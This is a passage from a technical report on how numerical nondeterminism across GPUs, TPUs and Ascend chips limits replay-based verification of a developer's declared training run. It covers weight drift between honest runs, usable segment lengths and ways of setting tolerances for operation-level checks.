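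The exceptions were some models with weights stored as low-precision integers. Cankaya traced the variation to kernels that convert the integers back using atomic additions. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, gave varying results with one such kernel and identical results with another kernel for the same kind of compressed weights.

Batch size can change the results because it changes the matrix shapes, and cuBLAS may then choose another kernel. The content of the other texts in the batch made no difference in any test. When the model processed whole prompts at once, as it does in the forward pass of training, the effect of batch size disappeared for prompts above about 4,000 tokens. A replay of a run on shorter texts would need the developer's exact batch shapes on each chip.

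These tests covered only inference, which has no backward pass, where atomic additions are more common. Cankaya points out that FlashAttention-3, a version written for Nvidia's Hopper chips, uses them in some of its backward code to accumulate the gradients of queries, keys and values. It has a deterministic option that makes the blocks take turns. Some fused normalisation kernels also use atomic additions.

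DeepSeek shows that a developer can remove this randomness from training at scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its V4 models, describes three changes to the backward pass:

- In attention, each processor group on the GPU adds its gradients in a separate buffer, and a final step adds the buffers in a fixed order.
- In the mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, the software sorts the tokens in advance and gives each sending chip its own buffer, so chips no longer compete for places in one buffer.
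- One small matrix multiplication still uses split-K, but it writes out the pieces separately and adds them in a fixed order.

DeepSeek's engineers made these changes mainly to help with debugging, such as finding the numerical cause of a sudden jump in the loss. They also replaced cuBLAS with their own matrix library, DeepGEMM, and dropped split-K in most cases, so that a token's result would stay the same wherever it sits in a batch. They report minimal overhead, and say the new matrix kernels match or beat standard split-K in most major scenarios. An earlier set of batch-independent kernels from Thinking Machines Lab reduced throughput by about 20%, according to Cankaya. The slowdown therefore seems to depend heavily on how much work a developer puts into the kernels.

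DeepSeek's fixed ordering applies within the CUDA stack. TileLang, the language DeepSeek uses for many of its fused kernels, turns off imprecise math shortcuts by default and follows the conventions of Nvidia's compiler, so that a new kernel can match a hand-written CUDA one bit for bit. DeepSeek also tested the speed of a fused mixture-of-experts kernel on both Nvidia GPUs and Ascend chips, and measured speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times on general inference work. The code it released for that kernel is the CUDA version. A checker with GPUs could use this code, but it doesn't show how the Ascend version rounds.

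### Which causes matter most on Nvidia GPUs

Cankaya measured how much a software update changed a model's hidden states, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. The measure was the distance between the two sets of hidden states divided by their size. Going from CUDA 12.8 to 12.9 on A100s changed none of the 29 layers sampled. Going from 11.8 to 12.1 produced differences of 1–5% in Qwen 2.5 7B, which accumulated through the layers. For comparison, rounding one number to BF16 changes it by at most 0.4%.

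Based on the release notes, Cankaya attributes the change to a revised list of kernels in cuBLAS 12.0. This fits the 12.9 result, since Nvidia listed no new A100 kernels for that update. The library version recorded for a training run can therefore matter a great deal or not at all, and only a test on the chip in question will show which.

While building a software model of the GPUs, Cankaya found that errors from different causes roughly add up, and ranked the causes by size:

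1. Number format and precision, including how a developer compresses the weights.
2. The attention implementation, such as FlashAttention or PyTorch's plain version.
3. The chip model.
4. Batch size, tensor parallelism, and whether the model reads a prompt or generates text.

Cankaya calls this hierarchy rough and gives no typical size for each cause. It omits library updates, even though one produced a 1–5% difference. Cankaya's earlier post, *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature*, supports the second-place ranking in the hierarchy. In that post, a change of attention algorithm remained detectable even when the rerun used a different chip, while subtler changes in the order of addition did not stand out as clearly.

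Every chip in the ranking comes from Nvidia. A checker who replays an Ascend run on an H100 changes the chip, the attention kernel and the library at once, and sometimes the number format too. If the errors add up in the same way across vendors, the total error should be larger than the difference between two Nvidia generations, but nobody has shown this for Ascend.

### The same causes in AlphaFold 3

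A second set of measurements comes from *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026), which studied AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. AlphaFold 3 generates five candidate structures for each random seed and ranks them. Pazienza kept the inputs, weights and seeds fixed and counted how often a different candidate came first after a change of chip or software. The study used two generations of Google's TPU (v5e and v6e), three Nvidia GPUs (L4, A100 and H100) and an Intel processor, but no Ascend chips. It included nearly 21,000 runs, all of them inference.

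The table gives the main results for 60 targets with five seeds each, or 300 predictions per comparison. AlphaFold 3 normally computes its trunk, the large network that processes the input, in BF16. A "matrix precision" setting controls how precisely the chip multiplies FP32 matrices.

| What changed | Top candidate changed |
|---|---|
| Recompiling the program on either TPU | 0% |
| Recompiling it on an L4 | 7.3% |
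| Attention kernel on an L4 | 13.7% |
| L4 to A100 | 12.0% |
| A100 to H100 | 20.7% |
| TPU v5e to TPU v6e | 18.0% |
| TPU v6e to L4 | 20.7% |
| TPU v6e to L4, both at highest matrix precision | 20.7% |
| TPU v6e to L4, both with an FP32 trunk | 20.0% |
| TPU v6e to L4, both with an FP32 trunk and highest matrix precision | 0.3% |

Recompiling changes results on the L4 because of autotuning. Before the run, XLA, Google's compiler for machine-learning programs, times several candidate kernels on the GPU and keeps the fastest. The timings vary, so two compilations of the same program can select different kernels with different rounding. Turning autotuning off removed the differences between compilations. A setting that makes XLA use only deterministic operations also removed them, but runs took 3–18% more time on the three GPUs.

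The deterministic setting made the L4 repeatable but didn't bring it closer to the TPU, and the two chips' top candidates still differed in 21% of predictions. Pazienza also found that 11.3% of the L4's predictions differed between runs with and without the setting. A checker who turns on deterministic operations for a replay may therefore get results further from those of a developer who left them off. The developer needs to save the kernel choices that autotuning made, or turn autotuning off for the original run.

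The precision results are the clearest evidence on which cause matters most. When AlphaFold 3 doesn't specify a precision for an FP32 matrix product, the TPU multiplies with 8 significant bits, the GPU with 11 and the Intel processor with 24. Specifying only that precision left the outputs of the TPU and the L4 differing as much as before, because the BF16 trunk still rounded differently on each. Moving only the trunk to FP32 also failed, because the chips then used their own defaults for the new FP32 products. With both changes, all ten pairs among the five TPUs and GPUs agreed on the top candidate in at least 98% of predictions. The runs took about 50% longer, and the coordinates still did not match exactly.

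A checker can't get this agreement by raising precision only on its own side. Switching to the FP32 trunk on the same chip changed the top candidate in 15.7–25% of predictions, about as often as changing chips did. The developer would have to train at higher precision too. A run recorded on Ascend could also use FP32 arithmetic that Nvidia's matrix units lack. Chen and colleagues list FP32 as a native format of the Ascend 910B's matrix unit, while the tensor cores in their comparison support at most TF32, the GPU format with 11 significant bits.

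Pazienza's counts only partly support Cankaya's ranking. Precision ranks first in both, but the second and third places are less certain. Changing the attention kernel on an L4 had about the same effect as moving from an L4 to an A100, and a smaller effect than moving from an A100 to an H100. Moving from an L4 to an A100 did not have a clearly larger effect than recompiling on the A100. This makes sense if the L4's matrix unit rounds like that of the L40S, a chip of the same generation. The L40S's rounding matches the A100's but not the H100's.

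The compiler also adapts the calculation to each chip. Pazienza compared the programs that the same version of XLA produced for the two TPUs from the same source code and settings, and found that 5 of the 34 matrix products in the input stage used different number formats on the two chips. A record of the source code and settings may therefore leave out part of the arithmetic, and a developer would have to save the compiled program to complete it.

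These percentages count changed rankings, so they exaggerate how far the numbers moved. The two best candidates often have almost equal scores, and a tiny shift can swap them. Between the TPUs, the position of the bound molecule moved by a median of 0.0165 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), about a tenth of the shift from a new random seed. Pazienza also added random noise to the trunk's output on one TPU. Noise of about two BF16 rounding errors (the uncertainty ran from almost zero to four) changed the top candidate as often as changing the chip did. A replay compares weights, so the size of the shift would be more useful to a checker than the number of swaps.

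### How complete the Ascend versions are

Replacing a CUDA operator with an Ascend one can introduce mistakes as well as rounding differences. Chen and colleagues write that CANN covers the core functions but lacks many of the less common operators. Their training software uses fused Ascend versions of softmax, normalisation and the AdamW optimizer. It also replaces convolutions, which are common in image models, with equivalent matrix multiplications, because CANN 8.0 ran convolutions slowly. They adapted their checkpoint conversion tool to handle this replacement, so a checker may have to convert an Ascend checkpoint before a GPU version of the model can load it.

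Zheng Yu reports more serious problems in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, after running two models based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 16 Ascend 910 chips. The Ascend version of vLLM rewrites or overrides large parts of the original, and its features only partly match the CUDA version's, depending on the release. Yu needed twelve patches. One fault silently corrupted the output when two groups of chips ran different layers. This happened because the software merged several separate streams of numbers at the boundary, then copied the merged stream into each. Yu also turned off two fused communication features that failed with image inputs.

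Ascend's vLLM also lacks a compiler that fuses kernels at run time. Its kernels come from the operator library or are compiled in advance, and it runs all other operations one at a time. An update that adds a fused operator could therefore change where the software rounds to BF16, even if the model code stays the same.

Yu tested one series of vLLM releases on one machine, using models chosen to be difficult, and expects later releases to fix several of the faults. The patched image-and-text model matched or exceeded its reference scores. Wen and colleagues tested only single chips with the newest software, so the 95% agreement they found between Ascend and Nvidia doesn't cover HCCL or older versions of CANN.

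Huawei treats some of these differences as normal. ATC, its tool for converting finished models to run on Ascend chips, removes, fuses and splits operators. Huawei Ascend's page for CANN 8.0 warns that results may differ from those of other companies' operators, and a newer page adds that a new CANN version, a hardware upgrade or a change in fusion settings can reduce accuracy. Both warnings concern converted models, so they are only indirect evidence about training.

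Huawei's development toolkit, MindStudio, compares a training run on Ascend chips with a reference run, often on a GPU. Its training guide treats an average loss difference of more than 1% over the first steps as a fault to investigate. For inference, MindStudio's *Foundation Model Inference Accuracy Debugging Guide* aims for "semantic equivalence" with the GPU version, which developers usually check by testing both on the same tasks. A model can meet both standards even if its weights are not close enough to pass a replay test.

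Chen and colleagues gave hundreds of identical inputs to their Ascend software and to a standard version of the model, and found average absolute and relative errors within 0.005. In a separate training test, they compared their software with another Ascend library, using the same data loading. The losses still differed slightly, which they attribute to different fused operators and to randomness in computation and communication. Software alone can therefore make two runs on Ascend differ, but this test doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

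Huawei's tools also test operators one by one, which is closer to what a checker needs. In Huawei Ascend's *Accuracy Pre-Check*, a developer records data during an Ascend run, copies it to a machine with GPUs and runs the same operations on both. An error in one operator then can't carry over into the test of the next. MindStudio requires identical bits for some operators and allows others to differ by a number of units in the last place. Huawei Ascend also reports the largest error and the share of values with a relative error below 0.1%. Fused operators are harder to compare because one may correspond to several GPU operators, as MindStudio's guide to reading the results explains. For npu_fusion_attention, the checker could compare the inputs and the final output, but the attention scores and weights computed in between may never reach memory.

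## How far apart do two honest training runs drift?

Unlike an operator-by-operator test, a training run never resets its inputs, so a rounding difference in one step affects all later steps. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) trained the same language model several times on Nvidia H200 GPUs, with identical starting weights, data and code. After 100 steps, the weights of two runs differed by about 2%. After a full run of 69,369 steps, the weights were more than 90% as far apart as those of models with different random starting points, but the loss curves were still close.

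### How a rounding difference grows

Let W(t) be the developer's weights after step t, and W′(t) the checker's. Under the simple update rule with learning rate η, the gap between them, d(t) = W′(t) − W(t), changes as follows:

d(t+1) = d(t) − η · [g(W′(t)) − g(W(t))] − η · e(t)

Here g(W) is the gradient that the developer's chip would compute at weights W, and e(t) is the new rounding difference that the checker's chip adds in this step. The term in brackets is the effect of the old gap on the new gradient. While the gap is small, this term is close to H · d(t), where H, the Hessian, is a matrix that gives the rate at which each part of the gradient changes as each weight moves. So

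d(t+1) ≈ (I − ηH) · d(t) − η · e(t)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Each step multiplies the old gap and then adds a fresh one. Where the loss curves gently upward, like the inside of a bowl, the multiplier is below 1 and the gap shrinks. Where the loss is flat, the gap stays as it is. Where the loss curves downward, like a ridge, the multiplier is above 1 and the runs move apart down opposite sides. A multiplier of 1.09 doubles the gap about every eight steps and makes it about 5,500 times larger in 100.

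Adam can turn a tiny difference between two runs into a much larger one in a single step. On the first step of a new run, it moves nearly every weight by about the learning rate, η, even when the gradient is tiny. If one chip computes a weight's gradient as 0.0000001 and the other computes −0.0000001, plain gradient descent would move the two copies of the weight 0.0000002 × η apart. Adam, with the usual constant of 10⁻⁸ in its denominator, moves them about 1.8 × η apart, which is about nine million times as far. Later in a run, Adam's running averages include many earlier gradients, so one flipped sign matters much less. A replay that loads these averages from the checkpoint has the same protection.

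Mixture-of-experts models can also turn small differences into large ones, because a difference in the last bit can send a token to a different sub-network when the sub-networks' scores are nearly tied.

### Why the loss can agree when the weights do not

A checker can compare the loss at each step, the weights at the end of a segment, or the behaviour of the finished model. These measures can disagree about the same two runs. For weights, Chang and colleagues use the relative distance

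‖W′ − W‖₂ / ‖W‖₂

which is the straight-line distance divided by the size of the reference weights. Identical weights give 0, and replacing every weight with zero gives 1. Two unrelated sets of weights of equal size give about 1.41, the square root of 2, because random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost perpendicular.

The loss is an average over all the predictions in a batch, and very different weights can produce the same predictions. For example, suppose a tiny network computes 2 · r(3x) + 5 · r(x), where r replaces negative numbers with zero. Swapping its two units gives 5 · r(x) + 2 · r(3x), which has the same output for every x, but the list of weights changes from (3, 1, 2, 5) to (1, 3, 5, 2), a relative distance of 0.82. Real training runs are unlikely to produce an exact swap, but they can reach different weights that compute nearly the same thing. Weights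 can also differ along the flat directions in the equation above, because a gap there barely affects the loss and training doesn't shrink it.

### Rebuilding a run from the same seed

Chang and colleagues rebuilt runs from DataDecide, a public set of models from the research institute Ai2. They matched the initial weights and data order exactly, but could not match the GPU type or the exact library versions.

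They checked a 150-million-parameter rebuild using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. They wanted its perplexity on each of eleven held-out text sets to stay within 1% of the original's at every evaluation, a difference of about 0.01 in loss. The largest difference was 4.7%, at step 10,000, and one set still differed by 2.0% at the end of the run, step 38,157.

They then retrained the model on their own GPUs for 7,500 steps. Between steps 1,250 and 7,500, the largest difference at each evaluation was 2.6–15.6% between their two runs, compared with 2.1–4.5% between the first rebuild and the original. The 1% tolerance was therefore smaller than the variation between runs on the H200 itself, at least with the kernels they used. They made this diagnosis only after seeing the failure, but their later billion-parameter runs support it.

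The table shows how the relative distance between weights grew.

| Steps | Parameters | Two H200 runs, same seed | H200 run and original, same seed | Runs with different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 0.0000025 | | |
| 100 | 1 billion | 0.019–0.020 | | |
| 1,250 | 150 million | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.41 |
| 69,369 | 1 billion | 1.32 | 1.34 | 1.42 |

After one step, 93 to 96 of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed. The loss, logged to four digits, first differed somewhere between steps 7 and 26. Chang and colleagues suspect the cause is the backward pass of the attention kernel, which adds up gradients in a varying order, but they did not test it separately.

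The distance grew about 7,600-fold between steps 1 and 100, an average of about 9% per step. If each step had only added a difference as large as the first, the distance after 100 steps would have been at most 0.00025, about 1/76 of the measured distance. Part of the growth may come from the learning rate, which developers often raise gradually at the start of a run. The rest fits the multiplication in the equation above.

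At 1,250 steps, the two H200 runs were further apart than either would be from a model with every weight set to zero. The billion-parameter runs had reached about 85% of the distance between runs with different seeds by step 2,500, and 94% by step 35,000. Switching the GPU and libraries barely changed the final distance (1.34 instead of 1.32), probably because random variation on the H200s had already driven the runs almost as far apart as they could get.

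These differences barely affected the loss. After step 10,000, the two reruns of the billion-parameter model had losses on held-out text within 0.0082 and 0.0110 of the average of three original runs with different seeds. The original runs differed from that average by up to 0.0083. A checker who looked only at these losses could not tell a rerun of the declared run from a run with another seed.

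This kind of random drift can be avoided on matching hardware. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which presents a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, reports bit-exact replay of stretches of training for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using the same type of accelerator and the same software stack. Between two vendors' chips, the repeatable differences would remain, and training can amplify them in the same way.

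### Loss gaps between chips and between formats

*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares AMD's MI350X with Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip, as a baseline for its method of making the two match exactly. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the Ling 2.0 report from Inclusion AI's Ling Team, compares Nvidia's Hopper GPUs with "non-Hopper" GPUs from an unnamed maker. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) compares number formats on Ascend chips alone, which gives a sense of how much a change of format matters.

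| Source | What differed | Model | Length | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyner and colleagues | AMD MI350X or Nvidia GB200, web text | Qwen3-8B in MXFP4 | 200 steps | median 0.75%, up to 13.34% |
| Rhyner and colleagues | AMD MI350X or Nvidia GB200, computer code | Qwen3-8B in MXFP4 | 200 steps | median 1.19%, up to 20.10% |
| Rhyner and colleagues | number of MI350X chips and division of work | Qwen3-8B in MXFP4 | 200 steps | up to 4.2% on web text, 3.0% on code |
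| *Every Activation Boosted* | Hopper or non-Hopper GPUs | Ling-flash-2.0, 103 billion parameters | more than 1,000 steps | mean within one-thousandth |
| *Every Activation Boosted* | FP8 or BF16 | Ling-1T, 1 trillion parameters | 900 billion tokens | about 0.1% on average, at most 0.25% |
| *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* | HiFloat4 or BF16, both on Ascend | 1, 8 and 30 billion parameters | 50 billion tokens | 1.19%, 0.85% and 0.88% |

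In the AMD–Nvidia comparison, both runs started from the same pretrained weights and optimizer state and read the same text in the same order. Each used its vendor's matrix library and a fast attention kernel written for that chip. Rhyner and colleagues made the other operations match, so an ordinary port would probably have more sources of difference. The losses already differed at step 0, before the first weight update, so rounding in the forward pass was enough to separate the runs. Each vendor's run gave the same losses on one GPU as on four, in an arrangement that didn't split any sum between GPUs. The gap therefore comes from repeatable differences between the vendors.

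Two features of this test probably made the gap larger than it would be in a big pretraining run. Each step used one 4,096-token text, so an awkward text could move the loss a lot, whereas Ling-flash-2.0 trained with a batch size of 8,352. The test also used MXFP4, which is much more sensitive than BF16. When Rhyner and colleagues took the model before this training and split it across four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many of its next-token predictions changed under MXFP4 as under BF16. That comparison used one vendor's chips throughout, apparently AMD's.

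The Ling figure is easier to misread because it is the mean of differences that swing around zero, so positive and negative differences cancel out. Two runs whose losses differed by +5% and −5% on alternate steps would have a mean difference of zero. The team also changed the training data at the switch and did not load the optimizer's saved averages, which raised the loss over the first 1,000 steps. The result is good evidence that the new GPUs did not make training worse, but it is little help in estimating the size of the difference at any one step, which a replay would compare.

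*Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) reports that the three loss curves "closely overlap" when LLaMA-8B and Qwen-7B are trained for 500 steps on AMD chips, on Nvidia chips and on a mixture of the two. Curves that look the same on a plot can still differ by 1%, which would matter to a checker.

Format changes make loss even harder to use as a check. Switching from BF16 to HiFloat4 on Ascend changed the loss by about as much as the median change from switching vendors in the MXFP4 test. On the same Ascend chips, the loss gap for NVFP4 was only 0.01 to 0.14 percentage points larger than for HiFloat4. A checker could therefore replay the run in the wrong 4-bit format and still get almost the right loss.

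Published comparisons between Ascend and Nvidia are less precise. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), from the developers of China Telecom's TeleChat models, describes a "substantial loss divergence" between hardware platforms before a run on thousands of chips. The engineers loaded the same weights and data on both platforms, matched the settings, and compared the forward passes. They fixed the problem and report consistent loss curves afterwards, but don't say how close the curves were. A software fault on one platform can be mistaken for honest drift caused by rounding. In the MindVL paper, Chen and colleagues compared their Ascend software with training tools from the Nvidia ecosystem and found similar loss curves with minor discrepancies.

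### Does the finished model behave the same way?

Benchmark scores tend to agree even when the training chips differ. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) trained two 0.5-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens, one on a Cerebras CS-2, a machine built around a single wafer-sized chip, and the other on Nvidia A100s. Their scores on eight benchmarks differed by at most 0.39% in relative terms. Some of this agreement is weak evidence, though, because weak models can easily agree by scoring near the level of guessing. Both models scored about 19% on one test with four answer options and 18% on another, where guessing would give 25%, and about 49% on a test with two options.

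On general image and text benchmarks in the MindVL paper, models trained with the Ascend software scored within 1.5 points of models trained with Llama-Factory, a tool from the Nvidia ecosystem.

Differences appear when researchers compare individual responses. Chang and colleagues gave their models the same safety training, then tested them on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into answering harmful requests. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each prompt and correlated these rates between models. Two models built on the same pretraining run, with their safety-training data in different orders, had a correlation of 0.985. Models built on separate pretraining runs with the same seed had an average correlation of 0.844, close to the 0.814 for different seeds. The correlation between the two H200 reruns was only 0.011 higher than the correlation between the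 first rerun and the original, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

A model's outputs can also change when its weights don't. Rhyner and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B 32 general-knowledge questions, always taking the most likely next token. They compared answers produced one at a time on a single AMD GPU with answers produced in batches of four across four GPUs. None of the 32 answers matched in ordinary MXFP4 arithmetic, and 25 matched in BF16 with deterministic settings. A checker who compares two models' outputs therefore has to run both models the same way, or the test will include differences unrelated to training.

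### What engineers accept when they move training to Ascend

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TrainBridge*, moved training programs from Nvidia H100 GPUs to Ascend 910C chips, then used AI coding agents to speed them up. One program trained Qwen3-0.6B from random weights for 2,000 steps, on 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step. They accepted a faster version if its final validation loss was within 0.01 of the first Ascend port's. Both versions ran on Ascend, so the threshold doesn't limit the gap to the H100 run. They applied the same limit to an image-and-text model, and to the final training loss of an image classifier.

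The target for a small language model based on NanoGPT came from the GPU version. The Ascend program had to reach a validation loss below 3.28 at the same training step. The target had no lower limit on the loss, so a program that learned faster because of an unintended change would also pass.

A difference of 0.01 in loss is about 1% in perplexity, the tolerance that the DataDecide rebuild failed to meet. The comparison isn't exact, because that rebuild had to pass on eleven sets of text at every evaluation, while the Ascend programs only had to match once. But it suggests that an honest rerun could fail a limit of this size.

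Other standards are looser, including MindStudio's 1% limit on early loss differences. According to the documentation of verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning, rewards on Ascend should stay within a mean absolute error of 4% of those on an A100 with the same settings. This figure is based on experience and applies to GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

Some teams test whether the differences between runs are biased in one direction, rather than how large they are. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), when Beam's developers move training between clusters, they collect the loss differences at each step, plot them as a histogram and test statistically whether their mean is zero. They also generate the initial weights on CPUs, because PyTorch can produce different random numbers from the same seed on different generations of hardware. A checker who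 replays the first segment should therefore load the initial weights from a file.

These standards suit engineers, who want to know whether the new chips train an equally good model. They are less useful for checking whether the developer did the training it declared, because a run with a different seed or a reshuffled dataset could pass most of these tests. Weights carry more information about the particular run, but only if the replayed segment is short.

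### How long can a segment be?

Drift matters in proportion to how far training moves the weights. For a segment of k steps that starts from checkpoint W(i), the useful ratio is

r(k) = ‖W′(i+k) − W(i+k)‖₂ / ‖W(i+k) − W(i)‖₂

The numerator of r is the distance between the replay and the record, and the denominator is the distance the weights moved in the recorded segment. If the checker did no training and submitted W(i), r would be 1. An honest replay that drifts until r is close to 1 therefore matches the record about as poorly as a replay that did no training.

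Nobody seems to have published this ratio for two vendors' chips, but the distances measured on the H200s give some guidance. Segments of 1,000 steps or more look too long for comparing weights, at least early in a run and with kernels that add numbers in a random order. By 1,250 steps, the distance between honest runs exceeded the size of the weights. At 100 steps it was only 2% of that size, so segments of up to about 100 steps could work, depending on how far the weights moved in those steps. The published distances don't show that movement.

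Changing vendors probably shortens the usable segment, since the two runs start with a larger rounding difference. If that difference were 100 times the one between two H200s and then grew by the same 9% per step, the runs would reach any given distance about 50 steps sooner. This is a rough calculation from one model on one type of GPU. The H200 runs also started from random weights. A replay that starts in the middle of a run, with Adam's averages loaded, may drift more slowly.

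The drift does not carry over from one segment to the next, because the checker loads the developer's recorded weights at the start of each. A developer can limit the drift by saving checkpoints more often, but this takes more storage. At 3.4 terabytes per checkpoint, the size estimated earlier for a model with 285 billion parameters, saving one every 100 steps over 70,000 steps would take about 2.4 petabytes. The developer could instead save pairs of checkpoints a few steps apart, with longer gaps between pairs, but the training in those gaps would go unchecked.

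The shortest segment is a single step, so there is no earlier gap to grow. Under the simple update rule, r(1) is the size of the rounding difference in the gradient divided by the size of the gradient. A laboratory with one Ascend chip and one Nvidia GPU could measure r(1) for a small model, then repeat the measurement after 10 and 100 steps to see how quickly the gap grows. The published comparisons between Ascend and Nvidia use losses, rewards and benchmark scores, and none seems to report the distance between weights, even after one step.

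## How is a tolerance set?

A checker sets a tolerance by finding out how far apart honest results can be and adding a safety margin. It can calculate this distance using the rules of floating-point arithmetic, or measure it by running the same work on both kinds of chip. The distance depends on what the checker compares.

| What the checker compares | What both sides start from | Main difficulty |
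|---|---|---|
| Output of one operation, such as a matrix multiplication | the same input numbers | a training step has thousands of operations, and the developer must supply their inputs and outputs |
| Weights at the end of a segment | the same checkpoint and data | small differences grow with every step |
| Behaviour of the checkpoint | the same test texts | models with very different weights can behave alike |

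A checker can also combine these, for example by comparing weights first and looking at single operations only if the weights differ too much.

### Why each replay starts from the developer's checkpoint

Replaying a whole training run from the developer's first checkpoint fails as a check because the replay drifts too far from the original. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Proof-of-Learning*. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same initial weights and batches. They divided the distance between the two results by the distance between two independently trained models, so a value of 1 means that the repeat is no closer to the original than an unrelated model. The repeated run ended at 0.955. When they reloaded the recorded weights before every step and compared after each one, the largest distance was about 0.001.

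Deterministic settings in PyTorch lowered the ResNet-20 distance for the whole run to 0.57, but they slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point. They did not reduce the distance similarly for ResNet-50, a larger classifier. Reloading a checkpoint every 390 steps brought the ResNet-20 distance below 0.57 without any special settings.

Reloading the developer's weights resets the gap between the two runs to zero, so the tolerance only has to cover the drift within one segment, however long the run is.

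The checker accepts the developer's checkpoint as the starting point for each new segment, including any deviation within the tolerance. This is harmless if the deviations are ordinary rounding differences, but a dishonest developer could push the weights in the same direction by slightly less than the tolerance in each of 700 segments. Every replay would pass, and none would measure the total deviation.

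The differences between two vendors' chips are largely repeatable, so averaging several replays would not remove them, and the tolerance still has to cover them. Jia and colleagues model hardware noise as an independent random draw at every step, which describes these differences poorly.

### Calculating a bound for one operation

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate tolerance for each operation in a model. The method is meant for customers who pay a provider to run an open model and cannot see whether the provider ran it faithfully. A challenger repeats the calculation on its own GPU and can dispute the result. The provider corresponds to the developer, and the challenger to the checker. TAO stands for "tolerance-aware optimistic" verification, where "optimistic" means that a result stands unless somebody challenges it within a set time.

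TAO calculates one kind of tolerance from the IEEE 754 standard. Under the standard, each addition returns the exact sum multiplied by (1 + δ), where |δ| is at most the unit roundoff u. If a chip adds n numbers one after another, the first number passes through n − 1 additions and collects an error from each. In the worst case, all these errors point the same way, and the computed sum ŝ differs from the exact sum s by at most

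|ŝ − s| ≤ γ · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

Real rounding errors usually point both ways and partly cancel. If they are independent and average zero, their total grows roughly with the square root of the number of additions. TAO's probabilistic bound replaces γ with

γ̃ = exp(λ√(n − 1) · u + (n − 1)u² / (1 − u)) − 1 ≈ λ√(n − 1) · u

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−λ²(1 − u)²/2). Yao and colleagues choose λ = 4, which gives at least 99.93%.

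For a sum of 4,096 terms in FP32, the unit roundoff u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. The worst-case factor is 4,095 × u, or about 0.00024. The probabilistic factor is about 4 × 64 × u, or 0.000015. Rounding a number to BF16 once can change it by up to 0.0039 of its value, which is about 16 times the worst-case factor and 256 times the probabilistic one.

The two factors for the sum apply to the total of the absolute values, which can be much larger than the result. For example, if the 4,096 terms each have a size of about 1, and the positive and negative ones nearly cancel to leave a sum of 64, the absolute values still total about 4,096.

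| Source of error | Relative size | Largest error in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Adding in FP32, worst case | 0.00024 of the absolute values | 1.0 |
| Adding in FP32, probabilistic bound | 0.000015 of the absolute values | 0.06 |
| Rounding the result to BF16 | 0.0039 of the result | 0.25 |

The worst-case bound now exceeds the BF16 error, while the probabilistic bound is still well below it. Neither bound helps much if the checker compares stored BF16 outputs, because neighbouring BF16 numbers near 64 are 0.5 apart and the tolerance has to allow for at least one such gap. To use a tighter tolerance, the checker would need the FP32 sums from before rounding.

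For an operation with several steps, TAO carries the error bound from one step to the next. Softmax, for example, first subtracts the largest score m from each score x, and the difference can be wrong by up to u(|x| + |m|). Taking the exponential multiplies that error by the exponential's value and adds a new error of up to 2u times that value. With x = 10 and m = 12, the subtraction can be off by 0.0000013, and the exponential, which is about 0.135, can be off by 0.0000002. The software has rules of this kind for about three dozen common operations.

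TAO searches for the operation that went wrong. It does not carry bounds from one operation to the next, because Yao and colleagues consider this impractical for deep models.

### Measuring the differences

The calculated bounds allow for errors that rarely happen, so TAO also measures the differences between real GPUs. Yao and colleagues call this calibration, and it has five steps:

1. Run the whole model on the same 50 inputs on several GPUs. They used Nvidia's RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100.
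2. For each operation, input and pair of GPUs, subtract one output from the other, number by number. Record both the absolute difference and the difference relative to the value.
3. Sort the differences and note their size at 22 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th.
4. For each percentile, keep the largest value found across all pairs of GPUs and all inputs.
5. Multiply that value by 3 as a safety margin.

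The checker uses percentiles because the size of an output changes with the length of the input, so there is no fixed list of numbers to set individual limits for. Percentiles also reveal small errors that affect many numbers at once. For example, suppose that in the worst honest case half the numbers in an output differ by at most 0.000001, and 99% by at most 0.000008. Tripling these gives tolerances of 0.000003 for the median and 0.000024 for the 99th percentile. A provider who shifted every number by 0.00001 would pass at the 99th percentile but fail at the median.

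The measured errors were far smaller than the calculated bounds. For Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, most measured errors were between 0.000001 and 0.00001, while most calculated bounds were between 0.001 and 0.01. The gap was similar for BERT-large, an older language model, and much smaller for the image classifier ResNet-152. Honest runs never triggered a dispute in the tests with measured tolerances.

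To test whether 50 inputs were enough, Yao and colleagues left out one input at a time. For at least 90% of operations, this changed their reported estimates of the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles by no more than about 2%. The largest errors are harder to estimate from 50 inputs, and they are where an honest run on an unusual input is most likely to exceed the limits, so the factor of 3 matters a lot.

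Taking the maximum over all GPUs suits a market where the provider might use any of them, but it makes the tolerance looser than necessary when the checker knows which two chips are involved. Suppose an operation differs by at most 0.000001 between Nvidia GPUs and by 0.0001 between an Ascend 910C and an H100. A shared tolerance of three times the larger difference would be 0.0003, which would allow a run on an A100 300 times the largest difference between honest runs on Nvidia GPUs. Setting a separate tolerance for each pair of chips avoids this.

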